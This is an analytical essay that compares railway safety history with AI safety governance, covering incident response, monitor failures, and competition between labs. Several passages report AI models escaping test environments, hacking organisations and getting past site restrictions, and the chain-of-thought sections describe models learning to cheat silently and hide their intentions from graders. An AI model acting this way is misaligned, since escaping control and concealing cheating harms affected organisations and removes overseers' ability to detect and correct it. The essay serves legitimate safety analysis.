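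Promises made after an accident also tend to lose urgency, as British Rail's did after the Harrow crash in 1952. OpenAI has done better so far, because it had many of its safeguards running within two months. Its promise will be harder to keep in a year or two if there has been no further incident and a competitor is ahead.

OpenAI's new rules also don't bind its competitors. Anthropic has admitted that its own models escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, according to TechSpot, so the problem was not confined to OpenAI. The 2008 Act, by contrast, covered every large freight railroad and passenger railroad, including those that had never had a crash like Chatsworth.

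OpenAI seems to agree that its own changes are not enough. On 9 September, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the "policy window" was open and urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. He also wanted companies to be required to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached. OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Lehane attributed the change of mind to a recent jump in what models could do.

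The four bills fit what Birkland found about disasters. Two concern independent safety assessors and AI auditors, who might help prevent another breach like the one in July. The third would protect children who use companion chatbots, and the fourth would require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders. These last two may be good ideas, but neither would keep a model off the internet. Their sponsors had them ready when the opportunity to legislate came.

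### Would an AI accident bring rules?

People who work on AI safety use "warning shot" for a failure that is bad enough to alarm governments but small enough to recover from. Some hope that a warning shot will lead to the rules that argument alone has not produced. Armagh, Chatsworth and the summer of 2026 give this hope some support. After the July breach, the Senate opened an investigation and OpenAI began lobbying for laws that would bind it. Lawmakers also have more proposals ready than they had a few years ago. But Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI safety by early December, and the incidents were more like Aldershot than Chatsworth, because nobody died.

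One objection is that people will disagree about the cause of an AI accident. Investigators can usually establish within days of a rail crash which train passed which signal, but with AI it may not even be clear whose model was involved. Transluce, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in September that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI did not confirm this, and the department found no sign that anyone had affected its systems.

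People who agree on the facts of an accident can still describe the failure differently. The September incident was a security failure, because OpenAI had left a gap in its network controls, and also an alignment failure, because the model used the gap. Lawmakers who see it as a security failure will want better isolation, while those who see it as an alignment failure will want better training or slower development. If somebody used a chatbot's advice in a biological attack, the developer could argue that the attacker might have found the same advice in a library. In practice, each side can use a disaster to support the policy it already favoured, although Birkland has noted that the term "focusing event" suggests that such an event clarifies a blurred issue.

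Better records of AI incidents would help. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations define, classify and report incidents differently, which makes cases hard to compare or learn from. Outsiders may also hear about an AI incident too late for it to have much political effect, whereas a train crash is on the news within the hour. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site, and the authorities did not learn of it until September.

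Another objection is that AI may do most of its harm in small amounts spread over many people. Railways show how little attention such harm can get. In 2006, 368 people died in collisions at American level crossings, more than died over 50 years in the accidents that the NTSB thought PTC would have prevented. Congress's 2008 law did include measures on crossings, but the main federal programme for crossing safety was spending $220 million a year. At that rate, it would have taken more than 60 years to spend the $14 billion that PTC cost.

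The comparison is not entirely fair to Congress, because drivers cause many level crossing accidents and safer crossings cannot prevent all of them. But it still suggests that legislators respond less to the total number of deaths than to how many happen at once. If AI systems gave thousands of people slightly harmful advice, or made many small errors in software, the damage might be too spread out to ever make the news.

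Regulators can partly address this by counting related incidents together. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites European financial rules under which firms group computer failures that share a root cause when judging whether the problem is serious. It also recommends learning from industries that report near misses. In 2008 the FRA was already piloting a scheme that let railway workers report close calls confidentially and without punishment. OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for publication, though the company settles disagreements about whether to publish.

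The most serious objection is that the first large AI accident may leave nobody able to respond to it. Railways could learn from disasters because even the worst ones left the rest of the country unharmed. A model that escaped human control or helped somebody start a pandemic might harm the whole country. An accident can serve as a useful warning only if it is a smaller failure that comes first and governments act on it in time.

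The number of warnings they need makes a large difference. Suppose that each serious accident has a chance c of being one that society can recover from, and that governments act only after k of them. If accidents are independent of one another, the chance that governments act before an irrecoverable one is

cᵏ

If nine accidents in ten are recoverable, a government that acts after the first has a 90% chance of being in time. One that waits for three has a 73% chance, and one that waits for ten has a 35% chance. The real share of accidents that are recoverable is unknown, and it probably falls as models become more capable. Safeguards that companies add after each accident would raise it.

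A contained failure can also be taken as evidence that the safeguards worked. In September the monitoring system detected the model within 15 minutes and nobody was hurt, but the model had reached the internet and the automatic shutdown had failed. Aldershot could also be read as a success, because both crews stopped in time.

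## Equipment that is installed but not working

OpenAI had an automatic shutdown in place when its research model reached the internet in September 2026, but the shutdown failed. Railways have long had the same problem. A company can fit a protection system and count it as installed, but still run trains without its protection. In one British crash, the train had two such systems and both were off.

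### Southall, 1997

On 19 September 1997, a high-speed train from Swansea to London Paddington passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train crossing its path. The crash killed seven people and injured 139. The driver had not braked for either of the two earlier signals warning him to slow down.

The Automatic Warning System (AWS) should have alerted the driver at both warning signals, and automatic train protection (ATP) should have slowed the train whatever he did. British Rail had piloted ATP on two lines, including this one, so both the track and the train had the equipment. John Uff's inquiry, which reported in 2000, examined why neither system was on.

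The AWS in the leading cab had a fault. A faulty AWS can apply the brakes for no reason, so drivers can isolate it, or switch it off, to move the train. This does little harm if somebody repairs the equipment soon. But Uff found that the maintenance system at Great Western Trains, the operator, had failed to identify and repair the fault. Neither the company nor Railtrack, which owned the track, responded properly once the AWS was off.

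The rules made it easy to keep running trains with the Automatic Warning System (AWS) isolated, or switched off. In April 1978 British Rail had barred trains from entering service in that state, with an exception for some trains on its Southern Region. By 1980 one division there was sealing the isolating valve in its working position. A driver who found the valve unsealed and the AWS off had to switch it back on and report the matter.

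If a fault appeared during the day, the 1997 rules required staff to take the train out of service at a suitable place, but only if this would not delay or cancel it. On a busy railway there may be no such place all day. Uff criticised Railtrack for having no rule that stopped a high-speed train from running normally without AWS. The company could have put a second person in the cab to watch the signals, or turned the whole train round, since the cab at the other end had its own AWS.

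ATP was off because nobody had to use it. It was still officially a pilot scheme, and drivers needed special training that not all of them had kept up. Great Western Trains let trains run with ATP off, and Uff blamed the company for failing to manage the scheme so that drivers used the system. Each system may also have made the absence of the other seem acceptable. A manager could tolerate unused ATP because the trains had AWS, and an isolated AWS because drivers are trained to obey signals.

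A court fined Great Western Trains £1.5m for safety offences. The company later required ATP to be on in all its high-speed trains, and took a train out of service if the equipment failed. The 1999 regulations that made TPWS compulsory also generally forbid anyone to run a train unless its protection system is in service, so carrying the equipment is not enough.

### Philadelphia, 2015

On 12 May 2015, a northbound Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph, where the limit was 50 mph. It derailed, and eight people died. The line had an older form of speed control that could brake a train automatically. Amtrak had set it to slow southbound trains before this curve, but not northbound ones.

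Amtrak treated the two directions differently because southbound trains approached the curve at up to 110 mph, fast enough to overturn if the driver forgot to brake. Northbound trains were limited to 80 mph on the approach and could take the curve at that speed without overturning. The sideways force on a train in a curve rises with the square of its speed, so it is about 2.6 times as great at 80 mph as at 50, and 4.5 times as great at 106.

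The calculation was correct for a driver who kept to the 80 mph limit and then forgot the curve. Amtrak had in effect relied on drivers to obey that limit when deciding whether to protect the curve. But this driver had accelerated well past 80. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that he had probably lost track of where he was while following radio messages about another train.

Amtrak had also installed positive train control (PTC) on this stretch but had not yet switched it on. Within days of the crash, Amtrak set the older system to slow northbound trains too, so cost cannot explain why nobody had done so earlier. The older system had been working as Amtrak intended, and no routine test would have shown a fault.

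### How often PTC works

PTC now covers nearly 59,000 route miles in the United States. In *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study*, Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026) estimated that it was protecting trains on four railroads 99.8% of the time, up from 95.2% in an earlier phase of the research. The study came out in July 2026, but its data are from 2018 to 2020, before PTC was in full service. The data come mostly from help-desk records, which often lacked a clear cause for a failure.

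On the worst of the four railroads, trains ran without PTC 0.52% of the time, almost five times as much as on the best. The main reason trains ran without PTC, across all four, was broken hardware on the locomotive. A crew usually cannot repair it on the way, so the train continues unprotected until it reaches its destination or a repair shop. Vieira and colleagues calculated that if this hardware ran two and a half times as long between failures, the time without PTC would fall by 45%.

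PTC also stopped trains unnecessarily, about 183 times per million train-miles across the four railroads, or once every 5,500 miles. An older industry goal allowed one false braking per million miles, although the newer measure counts more kinds of stop. Mistakes by people operating the system caused more delay than any other kind of failure.

If drivers are as likely to make a dangerous mistake with PTC off as with it on, a system that is off 0.2% of the time will miss one mistake in 500. That is a very small gap compared with the third or so of accidents that TPWS was expected to miss even when working. But drivers may come to depend on the equipment. In general, the share of mistakes that coincide with an outage is

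u × k

where u is the share of time the system is off, and k is how many times more often drivers make mistakes during outages than on average. If k were 5, PTC would miss one mistake in 100.

Hooey, Marfise and colleagues at NASA looked for such problems in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Study* (2021) by interviewing 40 railroad employees who had confidentially reported close calls involving PTC. They asked, among other things, whether drivers relied on PTC to handle the train and how long they needed to readjust when it failed. They identified four areas that deserved more investigation: training, drivers' acceptance of the system, its displays and alerts, and whether the restrictions in the computer matched the crew's paperwork. Interviews with 40 people who had all reported close calls can't show how common these problems are. A mismatch between the computer and the paperwork is still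 worrying, because PTC can be switched on and pass its own checks while enforcing the wrong limit.

### What a train may do when PTC is down

Before a trip, the equipment on the train has to start up and connect to the rest of the system. According to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), this failed on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains in 2023 because of faults elsewhere in the system, such as in the central computers or the radio network. The agency also knew of eight wider outages that each affected several trains.

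Until the end of 2022, the FRA allowed a train whose PTC failed to start to leave under certain restrictions, because it expected problems in the early days. Since then, such a train generally may not run. This removes the choice that staff had before Southall, but it can strand passengers and halt important freight.

In October 2024 the FRA proposed a compromise. If a fault stopped PTC from starting on several trains, they could run for 24 hours under the speed limits that already apply when PTC fails mid-journey. After that they would have to run at "restricted speed", slow enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see and never above 20 mph. The railroad could keep its trains moving for a day, but would then have a strong reason to finish the repair.

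A single train with a broken computer would not qualify. It would have to stay where it was, unless it was an empty passenger train going to have its PTC repaired. Even then, it could move only within speed and distance limits and with no other traffic in the area.

Railroads also switch PTC off to repair or upgrade it. Under the proposal, they would have to justify each outage, supply a safety analysis and show that the outage was as short and limited as possible. The FRA expected about 15 such requests a year. Three of these, each for an outage lasting days on a passenger line, account for more than 90% of the proposal's estimated benefits of about $9 million a year. These long outages are also when a railroad has the most to gain by playing down the risk.

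### Why graders should not read the chain of thought

The closest AI case is chain-of-thought monitoring, which works only if training has not taught the model to leave its plans to misbehave out of its chain of thought.

The grader that scores a model's attempts in reinforcement learning is often another language model. The developer can let the grader read everything the model wrote, or only the final answer and the actions. Suppose the grader reads everything, and the model writes that it will fake a test result and then does so. The grader gives a low score, and training makes both the stated plan and the faking less likely. The model can then avoid a low score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

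A model may well earn more reward by cheating silently. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds half the time, and the grader can spot a cheat only if the model mentions it. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the average reward is 0.5 for an honest attempt, 0 for an open cheat and 1 for a silent one. Training will then favour the silent cheat.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI heavily penalised a coding model for writing about its intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and went on cheating.

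Developers now broadly agree that reward signals should not depend on the chain of thought. The rule is easy to follow because the software only has to remove the reasoning before the grader sees the attempt. A developer who follows it gives up one way of catching cheating during training but keeps a way of catching it afterwards.

### How three labs broke the rule

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents at Anthropic involving models' chain of thought (CoT). Graders had access to Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because the company had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. With Claude Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed a tiny share of the reasoning near the end of training. A separate error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also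 affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI built a system that detects when graders have access to the chain of thought, and found its own breach by running the system on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses the results, which OpenAI shared with Redwood before publication. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the faulty grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

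Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google reported that shortcuts the model mentioned in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by reading the model's reasoning would have overestimated how much its behaviour had improved.

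| Lab and models | What went wrong | Extent | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4 | Unclear priorities | One model | Anthropic's risk report |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 | Technical error | Under 0.01% of samples | Anthropic's report on the model |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview | Separate technical error | About 8% of episodes, across three models | Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview |
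| OpenAI: several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking | Graders could read the reasoning | 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking | OpenAI's scan of past training, which it then published |
| Google: one training run | A penalty also applied to the reasoning | One run | Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon |

The driver at Southall could see that the AWS was off, but the people at the labs who relied on the safeguard mostly did not know it had failed. Anthropic's larger error went unnoticed for a long time, and OpenAI discovered its own only by reviewing earlier runs.

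In every case, the lab responsible disclosed the breach itself. Outsiders could hardly have discovered it, because they cannot see a lab's training software and usually cannot see its models' full reasoning. The published cases may therefore come from the labs that check most carefully and report most openly. A lab that has reported no breaches may have had none, or it may never have checked.

### Did monitoring survive?

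A breach does not necessarily ruin the chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that its accident had probably done little damage, and Redwood Research mostly agreed.

OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence. First, if reading the reasoning had strongly influenced the grader's scores, a grader that could see the reasoning should often have disagreed with one that could not. In fact, the two agreed about as often as two graders that could not see it but had slightly different instructions. Second, models' scores on a test of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought stayed roughly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault, and the score did not change. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

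This rules out a large effect, but a small one could have escaped notice. Two graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so the comparison could not detect a grader that changed its score in 1% of cases because of the reasoning. A small share of frontier training can still be many tokens. Redwood Research supposes a run of ten trillion tokens. If the faulty grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning swayed it 1% of the time, 1.5 billion tokens of training would have taught the model something about what to write.

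The most worrying possibility is that a model learns never to mention something it already mentions only rarely. Suppose that in one affected attempt in 1,000, the model wrote that it wanted more power for itself, and the grader marked it down. That would be only about 15 attempts per million (Redwood's post gives 150 because of a multiplication error), but the model might still learn to leave this out. Its score on the monitoring test would stay the same, and OpenAI would have lost the best evidence that something was wrong.

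Redwood's reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed statements of this kind at around 3%. He estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models. Even in the bad scenario, he expected the chain of thought to reveal most harmful actions when the model tried them. These are one person's judgements, and he pointed out that a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively would not find the published case convincing.

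Google's result is less reassuring, since unmentioned shortcuts became much more common. This difference makes sense because Google's accident directly penalized the model's reasoning for shortcuts, while OpenAI's showed a grader text that it seems to have mostly ignored. The amount of exposed training is therefore a poor guide to the damage, and 8% could matter less than 1.5% if the graders in the 8% case ignored the reasoning.

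Keeping graders away from the chain of thought may not fully protect it. Training on a model's answers can also change how it reasons, and labs sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which may pass on a habit of leaving things out. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that accidentally exposing the chain of thought to graders is not the main reason. The reviewer of OpenAI's evidence therefore thinks it would be a mistake to focus too heavily on this one rule.

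### How hard were the faults to find?

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have prevented the larger error with very little work. Somebody could have taken 100 random training attempts and looked at exactly what the grader received. If a fault affects a share f of attempts, the chance that n random samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With the fault in 8% of samples, checking 36 samples gives a 95% chance of finding it, and checking 100 makes finding it almost certain. The earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so a 95% chance of finding it would have required checking about 30,000 samples or more.

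An automatic test could cover many more cases. The lab takes a finished attempt, changes only the chain of thought, and has the grader score both versions. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader has access to the chain of thought when it should not. Redwood estimates that it would have taken someone a few hours to notice the 8% error, and a couple of weeks to build a fairly reliable process for checking training tasks before use.

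These estimates are probably too low, because they come from outsiders who already knew what the fault was, while the people who build training tasks have many other things to check. Redwood, which admits it is speculating, suggests that many groups inside Anthropic were building training tasks at once and nobody was responsible for making sure that all of them hid the reasoning from the grader. A passage from Anthropic's report, which a reader quotes under Redwood's post, fits this guess because it confines the fault to three kinds of task: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

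Redwood's more serious criticism is that Anthropic should have searched more widely after finding the smaller error in Opus 4.6. Anthropic noticed that graders had seen some of the reasoning, but a second fault with the same effect was also present and reached Mythos Preview. Redwood accepts that Anthropic did not rely much on the chain of thought in its published case that the model was safe, and expects the company to be more careful with the safeguards it does rely on. It also praises Anthropic for reporting the errors. Redwood worries that similar mistakes will become more likely as labs hand more of their development work to AI systems, and will do more harm once models are dangerous.

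### What counts as working

A safeguard should count as working only if somebody tests it under the conditions it is meant for. PTC does part of this before each trip, because it will not start if a component does not respond. A lab could do the equivalent by running the altered-reasoning test on every new training task before using it, and repeating the test during training in case somebody changes the software. Neither check would have helped at Philadelphia, where the equipment worked as Amtrak had configured it. To find a flaw in the configuration, someone has to ask what the system would do if a driver also broke the speed limit on the approach.

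Fault reports need to reach someone with the power to stop the work. At Southall, a driver had isolated the AWS, but nobody repaired the train or withdrew it from service. A lab that finds one exposed grader should likewise check the rest, and make one person responsible for confirming that the check is complete.

The hardest part is deciding in advance what must stop when the equipment isn't working. The rules in force at the time of the Southall crash gave priority to the timetable. The FRA's proposal sets limits that tighten after a day, so that nobody has to choose between safety and stranded passengers while a train is waiting to leave. A lab could adopt a similar rule and suspend the affected tasks until it has fixed the grader, while the rest of the training continues.

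But fixing the grader does not repair the model. A train is as safe as before once its AWS works again, whereas a model keeps whatever it learned during the fault, and later models trained on its output may learn it too. The lab can go back to a copy saved before the fault and repeat the training, which could be very expensive if the fault is old. Or it can keep the model and stop treating a clean chain of thought as evidence of safety. The lab would then need other evidence before release, just as a train without PTC has to run at a lower speed.

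## Adoption without compulsion, and what competition does to it

The Great Western Railway had installed a warning system between London Paddington and Reading by December 1908, though no law or regulator required it. This was the forerunner of the system that a driver had switched off before the Southall crash on the same line in 1997. The Great Western went on to equip all its main lines, but the other large British railways mostly did not follow for more than 40 years.

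### How the Great Western's system worked

The company called its equipment automatic train control. It worked at distant signals, which show a driver whether the stop signals ahead are clear. *The Great Western Railway Automatic Train Control* (Calvert, 2004) describes a steel ramp between the rails, usually 40 feet long, which lifted a metal shoe under each passing engine.

If the distant signal was at caution, the ramp carried no current. The ramp lifted the shoe, which broke a circuit on the engine, opening a valve that let air into the brake pipe. The air sounded a siren and began to apply the brakes, until the driver cancelled the warning. If the signal was clear, a battery in the signal box sent current through the ramp, which kept the valve shut and rang a bell. A flat battery or a broken wire therefore set off the siren.

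The Great Western adopted cab warnings mainly because of fog. Railways had to post men beside the signals in fog to warn drivers, which was expensive and cumbersome, and a warning in the cab could replace them. The company had also had a collision at Slough in 1900, when an express ran past danger signals and killed five people, so it could hope to save lives as well as money.

Its engineers first tried the system on two branch lines, and on one of them they removed the distant signals. They kept the signals in later installations so that engines without the equipment could use the lines, and possibly also because drivers were uneasy without the signals. Around 1930 the company decided to extend the system from 372 miles of track to 2,130 and to equip 2,334 engines. *Automatic Train Control on Great Western of England* puts the cost at about $1 million.

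### Why the other railways held back

In 1922 a government committee concluded that long use had proved train control devices practicable "beyond dispute". Railway Signal Engineer's *Train Control Approved by the British Ministry of Transport* (1922) reports that the committee thought train control could have prevented 71 of 193 accidents over ten years, and estimated the national cost at £4.66m. But engines often ran on other companies' lines, so the committee wanted the railways to agree on a standard before anyone installed more.

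Another committee, under the chief inspecting officer Sir John Pringle, reported in 1930. According to Railway Signaling's *British Report on Automatic Train Control* (1931), it recommended the Great Western's system as the only one that had proved suitable for Britain. It left each railway to decide what to do.

The other three large companies decided against it. The Ministry of Transport's *Report on the Double Collision which occurred on 8th October, 1952* (1953), by a later chief inspecting officer, G. R. S. Wilson, gives their reasons: the equipment was very expensive and would prevent few accidents, the Great Western's design was already 20 years old, and newer ones were on trial. They preferred to improve their signals. In 1938 the transport minister told MPs that the three companies were still waiting for trial results and that he had "no power to compel" them (Hansard, 1938).

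Cost was an obstacle, but the Great Western had shown that a railway could afford the system. Its extension cost about $570 per extra mile of track, compared with about $860 per mile in the 1922 committee's national estimate. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because prices had fallen and the national scheme also covered stop signals.

The companies were right that the accidents were rare. According to another answer in Hansard (1938), inspectors held 112 inquiries between 1930 and 1937 and thought that a warning system might have prevented 13 of the accidents, which is fewer than two a year for the whole country.

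Waiting for a better design probably caused more of the delay. The London Midland and Scottish Railway was developing the Hudd system, which used magnets so that nothing on the engine had to touch the track equipment. A company that bought ramps might have to replace them if the others settled on magnets. Waiting made sense in any one year, but the Hudd system took ten years to become reliable, and the war stopped work on another installation in Scotland. The Southern Railway had a better excuse because it spent its money on electric signals and train-detection circuits, which also guarded against signalmen's mistakes.

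In a debate recorded in Hansard (1958), the MP Philip Goodhart claimed that senior Great Western officials thought the other railways had refused the system largely out of jealousy, because it carried the Great Western's name. The government replied that the system was unsuitable for electric lines, where stray currents could produce a false signal in the cab. That was a good reason not to make it the national standard in 1948, but it explains much less about 1930, when most British trains ran on steam. Wilson accepted that the system could have worked on other steam lines with little modification, though this doesn't prove that the other railways refused it out of jealousy.

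Wilson did not list among the companies' reasons any worry that drivers would listen for the siren and stop watching the signals, though one might expect managers to have had it. He did insist that the equipment was an aid to watching signals, not a substitute for it.

### Harrow and the Automatic Warning System

The government nationalised the railways in 1948, and their new managers soon accepted that the main lines should have automatic train control. They chose to combine the Great Western's siren and bell with the Hudd system's magnets. Engineers were still testing the combined system on 8 October 1952, when an express from Perth passed a caution signal and two danger signals at Harrow, north-west of London, and ran into a crowded local train. A third train then hit the wreckage, and 112 people died. The line had no automatic train control. Wilson calculated that a warning system might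 have saved 399 lives on British railways since 1912, including those at Harrow.

Less than three weeks later, the minister told MPs that no passenger had died in a train accident on the Western Region, the old Great Western, from 1948 to 1951. On the London Midland Region, which included Harrow, about one passenger had died for every 18 million carried, according to Hansard (1952). Fatal accidents are too rare for four years to show much, but the comparison was easy for MPs to use.

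The railway now planned to equip 5,320 route miles for £17.3m, or £2.2m a year. Even if this had prevented all of the roughly ten deaths a year in Wilson's count, preventing each one would have cost about £226,000, a very large sum in 1953. The old companies had reason to worry about the expense. Wilson still advised that no financial considerations should stand in the way.

The rush after Harrow may have slowed the engineers down. Currey (1958), in *The B.T.C. Automatic Train Control System*, recalls that after one engine's successful runs, managers ordered the same equipment for 54 more. The designers protested that most of it was makeshift. They spent the next year correcting its faults and did almost no new design work. Then the equipment broke down completely. The ministry approved a redesigned system in November 1956, and the railway expected to have it on 300 route miles by the end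 of 1958, as Hansard (1958) records. The redesigned system became the Automatic Warning System (AWS).

### Two theories about competition between labs

The Great Western's example did not spread, but it did not harm the company either. People who think about competition between AI labs usually expect a safety measure adopted by one lab either to spread to the others or to harm the lab that adopted it.

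Anthropic has long hoped for what it calls a "race to the top", in which a lab that cares about safety adopts a practice and shows that it is affordable. Its rivals then find it hard to explain to their staff, customers and regulators why they don't do the same, so they copy it.

The pessimistic theory is that optional safeguards slow down only the careful labs. The online essay *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that safeguards take time and computing power, especially when a model fails a check and the lab has to retrain it. Careless labs skip them and get ahead. Better models attract investment and help build the next models, so the lead grows until the most advanced lab is also one of the least careful. Without regulation, new safety research could therefore raise P(doom), the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

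The author thinks the weakest step may be the claim that caution slows a lab down. Safeguards that take little work might not slow it much, and a careless lab might suffer failures that set it back further. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes a similar problem in research standards, where whoever adopts stricter ones first is at a disadvantage.

An example shows when each theory holds. Suppose two labs each earn 100 a year, and a safeguard costs 5 to run. If only one lab uses it, that lab loses customers worth 10 to the other, which refuses fewer requests. But the lab without the safeguard also loses p, because some staff leave, some customers object and regulators take an interest.

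| | Careful lab earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither uses the safeguard | 100 | 100 |
| Only the careful lab uses it | 85 | 110 − p |
| Both use it | 95 | 95 |

The rival earns more by copying if p is more than 15. With p at 20, it earns 95 if it copies and 90 if it doesn't, so it copies, and setting the example costs the careful lab only 5. With p at 5, the rival earns 105 by refusing, while the careful lab earns 85. If each lab grew in proportion to its earnings, the rival would be almost 1.9 times as large as the careful lab after three years.

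In general, if the safeguard costs c to run and moves customers worth s, a rival copies when

p > c + s

If a law binds both labs, customers don't switch, so each lab loses only 5. The careful lab then earns 95 instead of 85, which gives it a selfish reason to lobby for the law.

On the railways, s was close to zero because passengers had no reason to leave the Great Western over a siren in the driver's cab. The company therefore lost little by going first, and savings on fog staff offset part of the system's cost. But p was also close to zero, since the minister could not compel anyone and the accidents were rare, so the other companies had little reason to copy the Great Western.

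### How safety frameworks spread

OpenAI published a safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025. Other companies followed Anthropic much faster than other railways followed the Great Western, and this is the best evidence for a race to the top.

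A framework takes little effort to write, though, and drives no customers away. Governments also helped frameworks spread, by collecting the promises in Seoul and later by making frameworks part of California law and the EU's code of practice. Even so, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, urged Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai to publish a full one. Mistral and Z.ai had made the promise in Seoul.

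Labs have also followed each other in weakening their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all loosened or dropped promises to pause, and one of the institute's reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the example's terms, s is far larger for a pause than for publishing a document. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time.

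### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. They used public documents, news reports and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best. The experts judged companies against fixed standards, not against each other, but each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and published the results in July.

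| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
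| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

Even the best companies did badly on "existential safety", which covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.

In a race to the top, the weaker companies should be catching up. Of the eight companies the institute graded both times, only Meta's grade rose, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. This is only weak evidence against the optimistic theory, because the two editions are about half a year apart, the panel gained a member, and the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use that may have lowered grades.

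The pessimistic theory doesn't fit the evidence well so far either. The three companies with the best grades also make the most capable models, so caution has not yet made them fall behind. This doesn't show that caution helps, because a rich lab can fund more research of every kind. The essay also accepts that the top labs are close in capability today and predicts that the gap will open later. Competition may instead do damage by leading careful labs to lower their standards before anyone overtakes them. The weaker promises to pause fit that explanation.

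A more basic weakness of the grades, which the Future of Life Institute admits, is that they depend on what companies choose to publish. The institute cannot check most of this information and has to assume that official reports are true. It often cannot tell a company with poor safeguards from one that keeps quiet about good ones. Some precautions, such as spending to prevent theft of a model's weights, are too secret to grade. One reviewer also called the section on current harms "not a fully representative assessment" because it depends heavily on standard tests.

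The five companies that answered the questionnaire have the five highest scores. xAI did not answer this time and fell from fourth place to seventh. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more open, or openness itself may earn marks, since the institute counts answering its questionnaire as an indicator. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably disagree with that statement. These are only two of 37 indicators, so they are unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but small differences in the table mean little.

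### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders could judge labs better if they worked inside them. Independent checking is rare even in published research. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share citing such checks could be as high as 28%.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as its own employees. It compared these staff to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

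OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations the following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The others are Transluce, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

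OpenAI was probably not just copying Anthropic, even though it followed within weeks. It had its own reasons to act after a model reached the internet in September, and it had probably begun negotiating with four organisations before Anthropic's announcement. The comparison with bank examiners is also too generous, because a bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only report what it finds and is there because the lab invited it. Embedded evaluators are therefore most likely to work at the labs that need them least, since a lab with something to hide can choose not to invite them.

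### Liability and insurance

Labs face some pressure from the courts. Plaintiffs have brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. Such claims give labs a reason to protect vulnerable users, but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

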